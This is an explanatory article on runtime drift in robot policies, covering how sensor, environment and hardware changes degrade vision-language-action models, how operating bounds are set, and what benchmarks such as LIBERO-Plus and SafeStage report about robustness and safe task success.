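# Runtime drift in embodied AI: how robots degrade in deployment and how they are kept within their operating bounds

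## Robot policies, drift and operating bounds

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a drone or a driverless car. Many of these machines use a learned model to turn camera images and other readings into movement. Engineers train and test the model under one set of conditions, but the conditions change once the machine is in use. Lamps fade, dust settles on a lens, joints loosen, new stock arrives, or someone installs a software update. A difference between the conditions in training and in use is called a distribution shift. Runtime drift is distribution shift that arises or grows while the system is in service, within a few seconds or over many weeks. Makers and operators also set operating bounds, the limits within which the machine should stay. Drift can push a robot outside these bounds even if it passed every test.

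### The control loop

The state s describes the world at a given moment, including the robot's own body. It covers, for example, where the boxes lie, how bright the room is and the angle of each joint. Sensors turn part of that state into an observation, o = h(s), where h covers everything between the world and the data, such as the lens, the camera's mounting and the electronics. The policy π is a learned function that receives only the observation, not s itself. It turns the observation into an action, a = π(o), such as a target position for the gripper. The motors carry out the action, the body and the surroundings respond, and the world enters a new state, s′ = f(s, a), from which the loop repeats.

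Real sensors and bodies are noisy, so strictly speaking h and f give probabilities rather than single values. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) write one turn of the loop as a product, p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a), plus a term for the reward a learning system receives. The factors represent, in order, the starting state, the sensor, the policy and the world's response. Each can change while the others stay the same, so the loop is a convenient way to locate drift.

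Much current research on robot arms uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output robot actions. Engineers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data, mostly recordings of people steering a robot by remote control (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its model π₀. Its successor π₀.₅, from 2025, is still a common starting point, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry to a contest in simulated housework. The entry also controls the robot in another way, handing 14 of the tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some tasks that the VLA could not.

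An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. During an episode, a robot often takes tens or hundreds of commands a second, and a large model may not produce them that fast. Kadam and Parsa list about six outputs a second for OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on one desktop graphics card. To keep up, a policy can output an action chunk, a short sequence of H actions that the robot carries out before the policy runs again. π₀ computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds and can control an arm at up to 50 commands a second. The controller can also execute only the first w actions and then call the policy for a new chunk, as *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes.

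Executing actions in chunks delays the policy's response to changes. If a chunk holds 25 actions and the arm executes all of them at 50 a second, the arm moves for half a second based on one observation. If a box slips in that time, the policy cannot correct for it until the next chunk. Most VLAs also work from the current observation alone, partly because long histories take a lot of compute to process. Such a policy keeps no record of last month's images, so it cannot compare them with today's slightly darker ones.

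### Where drift enters the loop

A hypothetical warehouse robot arm lifts boxes off a conveyor belt and sets them on a shelf. It has one camera on a bracket above the belt and sensors called encoders that measure the angle of each joint.

Sensor drift changes h. The boxes are where they always were, but the readings differ because the bracket has slipped, the lens is dirty, or images reach the policy later than they used to. Small errors grow along the arm. If the shoulder encoder is off by half a degree and the gripper is 80 centimetres away, the gripper is about 7 millimetres from the position calculated from the readings. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe slower causes in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*. Sensor noise changes with temperature, and vibration and wear shift the calibration, the measured relation between a reading and the world.

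Environment drift changes which states a robot encounters, while the robot and its sensors stay the same. For example, a lamp over the belt dims, a supplier switches to glossy packaging, or a new rack narrows the space around the arm.

Model drift is a mismatch that develops between a model and what it should fit. The term covers two different situations. In the first, the policy stays fixed but the machine changes, so f changes and the same command produces a different movement. For example, gripper pads wear smooth, joints develop play, a new tool adds weight, or a mobile robot's motors weaken as its battery runs down. In the second, engineers replace the policy π but leave the checks around it unchanged.

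Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested how a change of policy affects such a check. Using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms, they trained a failure monitor, a small network that scores how likely a run is to fail, on one task. They then applied it unchanged after the task or the policy version had changed. On the original task, the monitor scored a failed run above a successful one 62% of the time, which is already modest. After the change, it did so 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so changing the task also changed the policy's weights (its learned numbers), and the drop cannot be attributed to software updates alone.

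*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how a mismatch can also arise when new weights run with an old action convention. If the units or scaling are wrong, for instance, a sensible correction becomes an unintended movement. The monograph therefore treats the weights, image preprocessing, controller settings, firmware and each robot's calibration as one configuration to validate.

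Sorting drift by where it arises in the loop is useful because different kinds need different repairs. If a camera mount is loose, it needs to be tightened and the camera recalibrated. If the robot repeatedly fails on a new type of bottle cap that the camera shows correctly, new demonstrations may be justified. According to the monograph, if engineers retrain the model after every deviation, it may only learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

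Drift is not always easy to sort into these types. If the warehouse starts to stock heavier boxes, the boxes are new to the policy, which is environment drift, and the loaded arm responds differently to the same command, which is model drift. Different causes can also produce the same observation, as when a dim lamp and a dirty lens both darken the image. Wibowo and colleagues construct an extreme case. A robot starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so neither change can be detected from the images alone. The changes can be detected only when the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

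### Other names for the same changes

None of this vocabulary is standard. For example, papers differ on what to call the change when a vision model trained on daytime images is run at night. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, call it covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, which would include night-time images. The paper on the software library *Frouros* (2022) keeps "concept drift" for a changed relation between inputs and answers, and calls a change in the inputs "data drift". In the terms used above, the night-time example is environment drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) recounts how new terms have kept appearing since a 2012 attempt to settle the terminology.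 Sinha and colleagues point out that even "out-of-distribution", roughly "unlike the training data", has no agreed precise definition.

Schemes based on the control loop also differ. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing learned controllers, has separate classes for motor errors and delays. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a shift when engineers compress a policy to lower numerical precision and its actions change, but not when the policy changes through further learning. Either change can cause trouble for someone who relies on a monitor fitted to the old policy. When reading any claim about "robustness to drift", it therefore helps to check which part of the loop the researchers actually changed.

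### Seconds, episodes and weeks

Timing is a separate matter from place. A change may be there before an episode starts and stay fixed until it ends, it may arise while the robot is working, or it may build up over weeks. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests fixed changes and mid-episode changes separately. For the warehouse arm the possibilities look like this:

| | Fixed before the episode | Arising during the episode | Building up over weeks |
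|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | A technician remounts the camera lower | A box knocks the camera | Dust collects on the lens |
| Environment drift | The night shift has rearranged the shelf | A worker parks a cart beside the arm | Glossy packaging gradually replaces matt |
| Model drift, machine | A mechanic fits a heavier gripper | A motor heats up and loses force | The gripper pads wear |
| Model drift, software | Engineers install a new policy | The system switches policy halfway through a task | Small updates pile up while the monitor stays the same |

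Which column a change belongs in depends on how long the robot is observed. Dust on a lens hardly changes during a thirty-second episode, so it is effectively a fixed condition in a single-episode test, and the drift appears only when episodes are compared across weeks.

Duration also affects how errors combine. Sinha and colleagues contrast sporadic errors, which a system may tolerate, with consistent ones. A drone that misses a tree in one video frame may detect it in the next, but if its vision model was trained on daytime images and it now flies at night, the same problem affects every frame. This difference is hard to see in training because engineers usually shuffle images from many trips and all kinds of weather, while a vehicle on any one trip tends to meet one kind of weather.

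Sensor noise counts as drift only if its distribution changes. If encoder readings scatter by a tenth of a degree around the true angle, as they did throughout training, there is no drift. There is drift if the scatter grows or is no longer centred on the true angle. Regular movement is not necessarily drift either. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule create a new scene each time, but there is no shift until they start moving randomly. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) similarly treats the temperature difference between summer and winter as part of a regular pattern. For a robot, this holds only if the training data covered the whole year. Even predictable winter conditions are a distribution shift for a robot arm trained only on data collected in July.

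Deliberate attacks differ from drift, although their effect on the loop can look similar. *RobustRLlib* groups sensor noise, sensor bias and bounded attacks together because all of them alter the observation. But an attacker, unlike dust on a lens, picks the alteration that does the most harm and can pick another once a defence is in place. A monitor that catches nine out of ten cameras that have slipped out of position may therefore catch none of the images an attacker has designed to get past it.

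### Operating bounds

Suppose the warehouse operator sets three limits for the arm, which together form its operating bounds. The first is that the light over the belt must be between 300 and 800 lux, the range in which engineers tested the policy. This range is part of the arm's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate, a term best known from automated driving. The second limit restricts the arm's actions by capping the gripper's speed at half a metre per second. The third restricts the physical states the arm may reach by barring every part of it from a keep-out zone, a strip of floor where staff walk.

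A lamp failure puts the arm outside its ODD, and because the arm cannot control the lighting, the system can only detect the failure and respond, normally by stopping. By contrast, software between the policy and the motors can keep speed and position within bounds by blocking a command before it does harm. Both kinds of check rely on sensor readings, but the bounds apply to the true state, so sensor drift can cause errors in the check as well as in the policy. With the half-degree encoder error described earlier, the gripper can be 7 millimetres inside the keep-out zone while a check that uses the same encoder places it on the edge.

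Drift and leaving the operating bounds can also happen independently. If the light fades from 750 to 350 lux, the environment has drifted a long way, but the arm is still within its bounds. An arm that reaches across the walkway on its first day, under the same conditions as its tests, has left its bounds without any drift.

Task success or failure doesn't show whether a robot stayed within its operating bounds. The arm may drop a box because its pads are worn, while operating within its bounds, at a legal speed, in good light and far from the walkway. It may also put the box on the shelf after cutting through the keep-out zone, and a log that records only finished tasks will count that as a success. Or it may place the box correctly at 200 lux, where nobody has tested it, so one good result is weak evidence about the next.

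In tests that check for it, robots often complete tasks while violating safety limits. *SafeStage* (2026) gave robot tasks a safety requirement and scored several current policies on both task completion and safety. In 23.90% of all attempts, the robot completed the task but violated the requirement, and these made up 70.84% of the successful attempts. Roughly a third of all attempts succeeded, and only about one in ten succeeded safely. The tasks were chosen to probe safety, so these results are weak evidence of how often violations occur in an ordinary warehouse, but they show that a success rate can miss many safety violations.

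*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) classifies every episode as a success or failure and as safe or unsafe. Failed episodes broke a safety rule far more often than successful ones, though failure and unsafe behavior can each occur without the other. Because a robot could earn a good safety score by doing nothing, the paper also counts the safe failures in which the robot never touched an object. There were none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and test suite, and the highest share was 7.2%.

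## How drift makes a robot policy fail

Drift makes a policy fail when the error it causes exceeds what the task can tolerate. Suppose the warehouse arm must pick up a box 50 millimetres wide with a gripper that opens to 80 millimetres. A gripper centred on the box has 15 millimetres to spare on each side, and if it is off by more than that, a finger lands on the box. Sensor, environment and model drift can all use up this margin, but they differ in whether the policy can correct the error from a new observation.

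### A camera that has moved

If the bracket slips and the camera turns by an angle θ, a box at distance d appears to have moved sideways by d · tan θ. For a turn of 3° and a box 0.6 metres away, the shift is 0.6 × tan 3° ≈ 0.031 metres, or about 31 millimetres. That is twice the arm's margin, and a turn of 1.4° would use up the margin. The shift grows with distance, so the same turn matters less for a camera on the robot's wrist. When that camera is 10 centimetres from the box, a 3° turn makes the box appear to move by only 5 millimetres.

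Added delay has a similar effect on moving objects. If the belt runs at 0.2 metres a second and images start to arrive a tenth of a second later than in training, each box is 20 millimetres further along than it appears.

A conventional robot program finds the box in the image, then converts the box's position into coordinates using the calibration, the stored values for the camera's position, angle and optics. If the camera turns by 3° or someone enters an angle that is 3° off, the calculated position is 31 millimetres out in either case. Many learned policies receive no calibration values. If the camera never moved during training, the policy's weights link each place in the image directly to a movement of the arm. Once the camera moves, those links are wrong, and a technician has no stored value to correct.

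*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how moving the cameras from their training positions affects π₀.₅, a policy that receives images without camera positions. On 16 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot with four camera views, the policy's success rate fell from 48.88% to 32.88%. On a real two-armed robot, successes fell from 25 in 60 attempts to 8. Success fell most on tasks with little room for error. In the simulation, it fell from 43% to 5% for stacking three blocks, but only from 90% to 82% for opening a laptop.

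The simulated cameras moved much further than a knock would move them. They swung around the workspace by up to 90°, and their distance and pitch also changed. When the swing stayed below 30°, π₀.₅ still succeeded in 43.38% of attempts. But small movements can also cause failures. Jadhav and colleagues ran SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Moving the camera by 3 centimetres and turning it by 3° raised the failure rate from 26% to 47%.

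### Wrong calibration values

Some newer policies take calibration values as an extra input, and three research teams tested what happens when those values are wrong. Each team changed only the values and left the cameras in place.

VersaCamVLA adds to π₀.₅ a module that combines images from any number of cameras, and each camera's position and angle, into a fixed-size representation. Han and colleagues added a random error to every camera's stored position and angle at the start of each episode and kept it until the episode ended. Success fell from 52.56% to 52.13% with typical errors of 20 millimetres and 2° on each axis, and to 50.38% with 50 millimetres and 5°. At the benchmark's usual 100 attempts per task, a two-point drop could arise by chance.

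*GeoProp* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image. It gives the policy the visual features from that spot, so that the policy can relate the arm's measured position to what the camera shows. This raised success on 15 simulated tasks from 61.2% to 68.5%. The method still outperformed the ordinary policy with position errors of up to 2.5 centimetres and angle errors of up to 1.5°.

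This tolerance may come partly from the method's coarse image grid, whose cells are 16 pixels wide. For a camera with a 60° field of view, an angle error of 1.5° moves the calculated position by about 5 pixels, which often leaves it in the same cell. Pitch and yaw errors did more harm than roll errors, as expected from the geometry. A pitch or yaw error shifts the gripper's calculated position wherever it is in the image, while a roll error rotates that position around the image centre and hardly moves it if it is near the centre.

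The third method, *AxisGuide* (Jang, Sung and colleagues, 2026), adds three arrows to the policy's visual input. They start at the gripper and show which way the robot's x, y and z axes point in the camera's view. In a simulated test of picking up a bowl from new positions, the arrows raised SmolVLA's success from 52.38% to 65.71%. When the calibration was off by 3 centimetres, success was 62.4%, 61.4% and 63.3% at angle errors of 0°, 3° and 6°. Jang and colleagues note that faulty readings of the arm's position would also displace the arrows, so the test gives some idea of how a biased joint encoder would affect success.

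Wrong stored values did little damage in these tests because the images were still right. The gripper and the bowl appeared in their usual places, and the policy could largely rely on that. Moving the camera changes the image, which is the policy's main source of information. An error of 3 centimetres and 3° in the stored values lowered AxisGuide's success rate by about 4 points, while a real camera movement of the same size lowered SmolVLA's by 21 points in the LIBERO test. The tasks differed, and Jadhav and colleagues had selected that camera movement partly for the harm it did, so the size of the difference means little, but the larger drop from real movement is consistent with this explanation.

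A knock to a warehouse camera would both change the image and make the stored calibration values wrong. None of the three experiments covers this case. VersaCamVLA's success rate barely fell when the simulated cameras moved (from 53.44% to 52.63%), but it received their new positions. In a warehouse, someone would first have to notice the knock and remeasure the camera's position. A policy's tolerance of wrong calibration values is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate a knocked camera.

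### Changes in light, colour and position

Dimming a lamp changes the brightness values that the policy receives, but not the boxes' shapes and positions or the correct movement. Whether the policy's action changes depends on which image features it relies on, and the training data often don't determine which ones it learns to use. If every box in the demonstrations was brown, a policy that identifies boxes by color and one that identifies them by shape will behave the same in training but differently when a red box arrives.

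In nine LIBERO tasks that involve picking up a black bowl, cutting the light to a quarter raised SmolVLA's failure rate from 17% to 38%, and colouring the objects red raised it to 39%. Neither change altered where anything was or how the arm had to move. Turning the walls blue left the failure rate at 17%, so a plainly visible change can leave a policy's success intact. However, Jadhav and colleagues chose the wall colour because it did little harm, so the result is not evidence that backgrounds are unimportant in general.

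A policy can also fail when only an object's position differs from training. Jang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations of a real arm picking up a pear from various spots on a table and trained a policy on them. When they placed the pear between those spots, the policy succeeded in 30% of attempts. In a simulated version with a bowl, the arm often moved towards a position like those in the training data, even though the bowl was somewhere else.

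Jang and colleagues argue that such a policy has memorised which movement goes with which image instead of learning how directions in the image correspond to directions of arm movement. Their arrows are a reasonable test of this idea because they don't show where the pear or bowl is. With the arrows, success with the pear rose from 30% to 50%. Two earlier visual aids, which mark the gripper's recent path or its position relative to objects, left success with the bowl at about 52%, the same as with no aid. Direction can't be the whole problem, though, because half the attempts with the pear still failed, and in some cases the arm reached the object but fumbled the grasp.

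### Motors and joints that respond differently

Suppose a worn or overheated motor delivers only 70% of each commanded motion. If the policy outputs an action chunk that should move the gripper 50 millimetres and then close it, the gripper moves only 35 millimetres and closes 15 millimetres short of its target.

If the policy gets a new image before the gripper closes, it can command the missing 15 millimetres. The arm covers only 70% of the commanded distance, so each correction reduces the error to 30% of its previous size, first to 4.5 millimetres and then to 1.35. The error from a turned camera is harder to correct this way, because each new image contains the same 31-millimetre displacement. The policy can avoid that error only if it steers by the gap between gripper and box within a single image, because both have shifted together.

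The effect of drift also depends on whether a command specifies a distance to move or a position to reach. A robot told to move 50 millimetres to the left falls 30% short. A robot told to turn a joint to 40° may still succeed, because the motor's own controller keeps pushing until the joint gets there, if the motor has enough force.

Jadhav and colleagues simulated the 70% case by scaling down every action. SmolVLA's failure rate on the nine bowl tasks rose from 17% to 28%, even though it received a new observation every half second and so had many chances to correct itself. The failure rate of a second version, which the team had fine-tuned themselves, rose from 22% to 58% on the same tasks. Both versions received observations equally often, so the benefit of feedback evidently depends on how a policy has learned to use it.

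Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, list three physical processes that weaken a motor's response: heat, limits on motor current when the arm presses against something, and supply voltage that drops under load. In their simulation, each process leaves a fraction of the motor's capacity, and the fractions multiply. If each left 80%, the motor would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. They chose the curves that link temperature, current and voltage to lost capacity for the experiment, rather than measuring them on a particular robot. The results therefore show how policies respond to weaker motors, but not how often motors weaken that much.

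Strong simulated heat did more harm on tasks that required precision. One type of imitation policy fell from 99% to 59% success at lifting a block, but from 65% to 9% at fitting a square nut over a peg. The heat also affected large models such as GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's three-billion-parameter VLA, which fell from 100% to 40% at lifting the block.

Sagar and Senanayake also heated a real low-cost arm by making it work under load. With all joints below 45 °C, the arm lifted an object in 20 of 20 attempts. This fell to 15 of 20 with the shoulder above 50 °C, and to 14 of 20 with both the shoulder and wrist above 50 °C. These are small samples from one arm and one task, but they show that a robot's own work can cause it to drift.

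Joints also wear over longer periods. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the OpenVLA model to a two-armed robot. According to Sagar and Senanayake, the OpenVLA team found a sharp drop in success when it retested the robot some weeks after training, and attributed the drop to wear in a few joints. The robot could not correct quickly for worn joints because it executed actions in chunks of 25, at 25 a second, so each chunk ran for a second before a new observation could affect the movement. The drop alone does not prove that the joints were responsible, since a camera or a lamp can also change over several weeks.

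Worn gripper pads cause a more abrupt failure. Two pads that each press on a box with force F can hold a weight of up to 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With a force of 20 newtons and μ = 0.8, the limit is 32 newtons, or a box of about 3.3 kilograms. If wear cuts μ to a tenth of that value, the limit falls to about 330 grams. Any heavier box slips, and the camera shows nothing unusual until it starts to slide. In the LIBERO simulations, cutting the fingers' friction to a tenth of its original value raised SmolVLA's failure rate on the ten long tasks from 26% to 37%.

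### How small errors grow

A single error can also lead to others. Demonstrations mostly show a competent operator doing the task well, so they contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. If the arm nudges a box out of line, the policy faces a scene unlike its training data, and its next action is more likely to be wrong. That action may lead to an even less familiar scene. A robot can therefore cause its own distribution shift even when nothing else in the room has changed.

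Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an episode has T steps, and that in situations which the demonstrator would encounter, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. Every step that goes badly costs one point. In the worst case the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t costs that step and all the steps after it, T − t + 1 in total. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. Adding up over all steps, the expected cost is at most

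ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

A policy's accumulated error can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross and Bagnell give the upper limit as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the average error rate per step, so the limit also holds when the error rate varies from step to step.

For an episode of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the sum comes to about 20 bad steps, and the simpler limit T²ε gives 40. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of bad steps would be only Tε = 0.2. Drift changes ε. If dim light raises the error rate to five in a thousand, the worst case rises from about 20 bad steps to about 100, half the episode.

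This is an upper bound, and feedback can keep a robot far below it. If the robot always gets back on course within k steps, each mistake leads to at most k bad steps, and the total is at most kTε. With k = 5, an episode of 200 steps and the original error rate, the total is at most one bad step.

Policies differ in how well they recover from mistakes. Kim, Finn and Liang compared several on the same two-armed robot. When π₀ failed to grasp a green pepper, it tried again. RDT-1B, another VLA, sometimes failed to put a bowl in the right place and then poured the ingredients into empty space. The team suspected that RDT-1B relied too much on its joint readings and too little on the camera. For a policy like that, one early mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as in the worst case.

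Action chunks can both limit and increase the growth of errors. With chunks of 25, a policy is called only 8 times for 200 actions, so an unfamiliar scene can lead to another bad decision at fewer points. When Kim, Finn and Liang gave OpenVLA chunks of 8 actions and a faster way of computing them, its average success on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 90.2%, and its success on the long tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%. They suggest that reduced compounding of errors was one reason, although the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. Those tests involved no drift, however. If a motor delivers only 70% of each commanded motion, a longer chunk lets a larger shortfall build up before the policy can correct it.

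### Failure rates under different kinds of drift

Jadhav and colleagues needed failures to test their monitor on, so they measured how often SmolVLA failed under several simulated changes. The table gives the failure rates, with the strength of each change in brackets. LIBERO-10 is the set of ten long tasks, and LIBERO-Goal has ten different goals in one kitchen. The three Spatial columns all use the nine bowl tasks. The first two differ only in their random seeds, and the third uses the team's own fine-tuned version of SmolVLA.

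| Change | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | Spatial, first run | Spatial, new seeds | Spatial, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Dimmer light | 40% (half, warmer) | 27% (a quarter) | 38% (a quarter) | 42% (a quarter) | 37% (12%) |
| Recoloured objects | 47% (red) | 30% (dark) | 39% (red) | 39% (red) | 31% (red) |
| Moved camera | 47% (3 cm, 3°) | 37% (5 cm, 5°) | 48% (5 cm, 5°) | 50% (5 cm, 5°) | 29% (2 cm, 2°) |
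| Wear | 37% (friction × 0.1) | 38% (friction × 0.03) | 28% (motion × 0.7) | 29% (motion × 0.7) | 58% (motion × 0.7) |
| Light and objects together | 62% | 53% | 78% | 77% | 45% |
| Light and objects, if the harms added | 61% | 45% | 60% | 64% | 46% |

For each harmful change, the team tried several strengths and kept the one whose failure rate in trial runs came closest to 40%. This is largely why the rates for light, objects, camera and wear are similar. The table therefore does not rank the changes by danger. A weaker or stronger version of any change could have moved it up or down the list, and no common scale equates 5 centimetres of camera movement with a given loss of light.

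The same team also tested SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with its own graded disturbances. On the Spatial tasks, the policy's failure rate was 14% under lighting changes at levels 1 and 2 of the LIBERO-Plus scale, compared with 13% under normal conditions. Cutting the light to a quarter more than doubled its failure rate on the same kind of task, so the results at levels 1 and 2 alone understate how much lighting can affect the policy.

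### When two changes coincide

In a warehouse, the lamp may fade in the same month that red boxes arrive. The combined test gives some idea of how such changes interact. In the first Spatial run, SmolVLA's baseline failure rate was 17%. Dim light alone added 21 percentage points, and red objects alone added 22. With both changes, SmolVLA failed in 78% of attempts, compared with the 60% expected if the two effects simply added.

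Adding the harms is already pessimistic, because an attempt ruined by dim light cannot also fail because of the colour. If the two changes caused failures independently, the success rate under both would be 0.62 × 0.61 / 0.83, or about 46%, and the failure rate about 54%. The observed failure rate was 24 points higher.

The run with new seeds gave nearly the same result, 77% compared with the 64% predicted by adding the separate harms. It used the same policy and tasks, so it makes a fluke less likely but does not show that the effect extends to other tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, the result exceeded the sum of the separate harms by 8 points, which could be chance with about 230 attempts per change. In LIBERO-10, the result matched the sum almost exactly.

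The effects of the changes were also additive in the third Spatial column, although the tasks and the red colour were the same and the light was even dimmer. This suggests that the interaction depends on the policy as well as on the changes. Perhaps the first policy could find the bowl either by its colour or by its contrast with the table, and failed when it lost both cues. The experiments did not test this.

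The task's tolerance can produce the same pattern. With a 15-millimetre margin, the warehouse arm can absorb a 10-millimetre error from either a turned camera or a weak motor alone. If both errors occur in the same direction, the gripper is 20 millimetres off and hits the box, but errors in opposite directions cancel.

Results for weakened motors are similarly mixed. In simulations by Sagar and Senanayake, a small imitation policy stacked blocks successfully 85% of the time under moderate heat. Adding current limits lowered that rate by 13 percentage points and adding low voltage lowered it by 14, but adding both lowered it by 66. For GR00T N1.5 lifting a block, the corresponding drops were 32, 44 and 77 points, so the combined drop was almost exactly the sum of the separate ones. An operator who has tested an arm in dim light and, separately, with red boxes therefore cannot calculate from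 those results how often it will fail under both conditions at once.

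## Measuring the loss of task success under drift

Researchers use a perturbation benchmark to measure how much a change harms a policy. They run the policy many times on an unchanged, or nominal, task and record its success rate, p₀. Then they make one controlled change, such as moving the camera, run the policy again with the same test of success, and record the new rate, p₁. The success drop is p₀ − p₁. If the warehouse arm shelves 95 of 100 boxes in normal light and 70 of 100 after the lamp has faded, the drop is 25 percentage points.

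A small drop in success rate doesn't always mean a policy is robust, because a rate that is already low has less room to fall. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s tests of changes during a task, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 64.6% to 36.4%. The rate for OpenVLA-OFT, the faster version by Kim, Finn and Liang, fell from 97.1% to 64.6%. OpenVLA lost fewer points (28.2 against 32.5) but kept only 56% of its nominal success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT kept 67%.

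### The LIBERO tasks

Robustness tests usually start from LIBERO, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. They mostly use 40 of its simulated tabletop tasks for a single arm, in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In LIBERO-Object, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. LIBERO-Goal has ten different tasks in one scene, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, such as turning on the stove and then putting a moka pot on it.

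Research teams usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks in nearly the same scenes. Several policies now succeed more than 97% of the time, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A policy can also score highly by memorising movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that make the usual grasping movement after someone has removed the object, or move almost identically when the instruction is meaningless. Its 2025 predecessor, LIBERO-PRO, tested for such memorisation by changing objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. Researchers still use LIBERO-PRO; for example, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports scores on it based on 100 attempts each.

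### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 40 tasks into 10,030 variants, each with one of seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for OpenVLA-OFT, taken from the original paper, and for three policies from 2025 and 2026.

| Change | What differs from the nominal task | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ | Qwen-RobotManip | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
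| Camera | Distance (up to double), position around the scene (up to 75°) or aim (2° to 10°) | 56.4 | 75.4 | 87.2 | 60.9 |
| Robot start | Joint angles before the first movement | 31.9 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 96.2 |
| Instruction | Wording | 79.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 88.7 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 86.8 |
| Background | Texture of the room or work surface | 93.3 | 94.6 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
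| Image noise | Blur, fog or distortion | 75.8 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position for the target | 74.2 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 58.4 |
| All variants | | 69.6 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 87.8 |

Changed starting positions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 65 percentage points from its nominal 97.1%. The policy's success under camera changes depended heavily on a second camera on the wrist, which the benchmark does not change. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4% of the camera variants. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera's image, three policies that also had a wrist view still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

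A small drop can also mean that a policy ignores the changed input. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, but it performed almost as well on LIBERO-Object with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell to nearly zero, and it often went for the original object. Its 79.5% success rate with reworded instructions is therefore poor evidence that it follows them.

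Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate variants and removed those that all or most of their test policies solved, which lowered the overall scores. They sorted the rest into five difficulty levels by how many of four policies succeeded, from level 1, which all four solved, to level 5, which none did. The levels don't measure a physical quantity such as brightness. The mild lighting changes that hardly affected SmolVLA in the tests by Jadhav and colleagues came from levels 1 and 2, so at least three of the four policies had already solved them.

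### LIBERO-Plus scores in late 2026

The π₀.₅ and Qwen-RobotManip columns come from a comparison in *GenPA* (2026). *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions. Its reported total of 87.8% doesn't match its scores for the seven kinds of change. The paper defines the total as all successes divided by all attempts, but weighting the seven scores by the number of variants of each kind gives 82.8%. The same calculation reproduces the totals for π₀.₅ and Qwen-RobotManip to within a tenth of a point. It is therefore unclear whether ΔWAM beats π₀.₅ on this benchmark. *GenPA* flags similar mismatches for two other policies.

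Camera changes and new starting positions remain hard for many policies. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the policy ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants. Its success rate was 80.0% overall and 94.9% under changed light, but only 65.7% under camera changes and 60.8% from new starting positions. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) redesigned only the part of a policy that outputs actions, so that it expresses movements in directions it chooses from the scene instead of fixed room directions. Their policy reached 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% from new starting positions. These were the best results in their comparison, but still the policy's two lowest scores.

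Other policies have different weaknesses. ΔWAM performs well from new starting positions but poorly with new layouts. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% success under camera changes but only 53.5% under changed light and 55.6% with new backgrounds. Its success fell from 80.4% at level 1, which contains the variants that all four reference policies had solved, to 53.3% at level 5, which contains those that none had solved. The difficulty rating of a change therefore depends partly on which reference policies are used.

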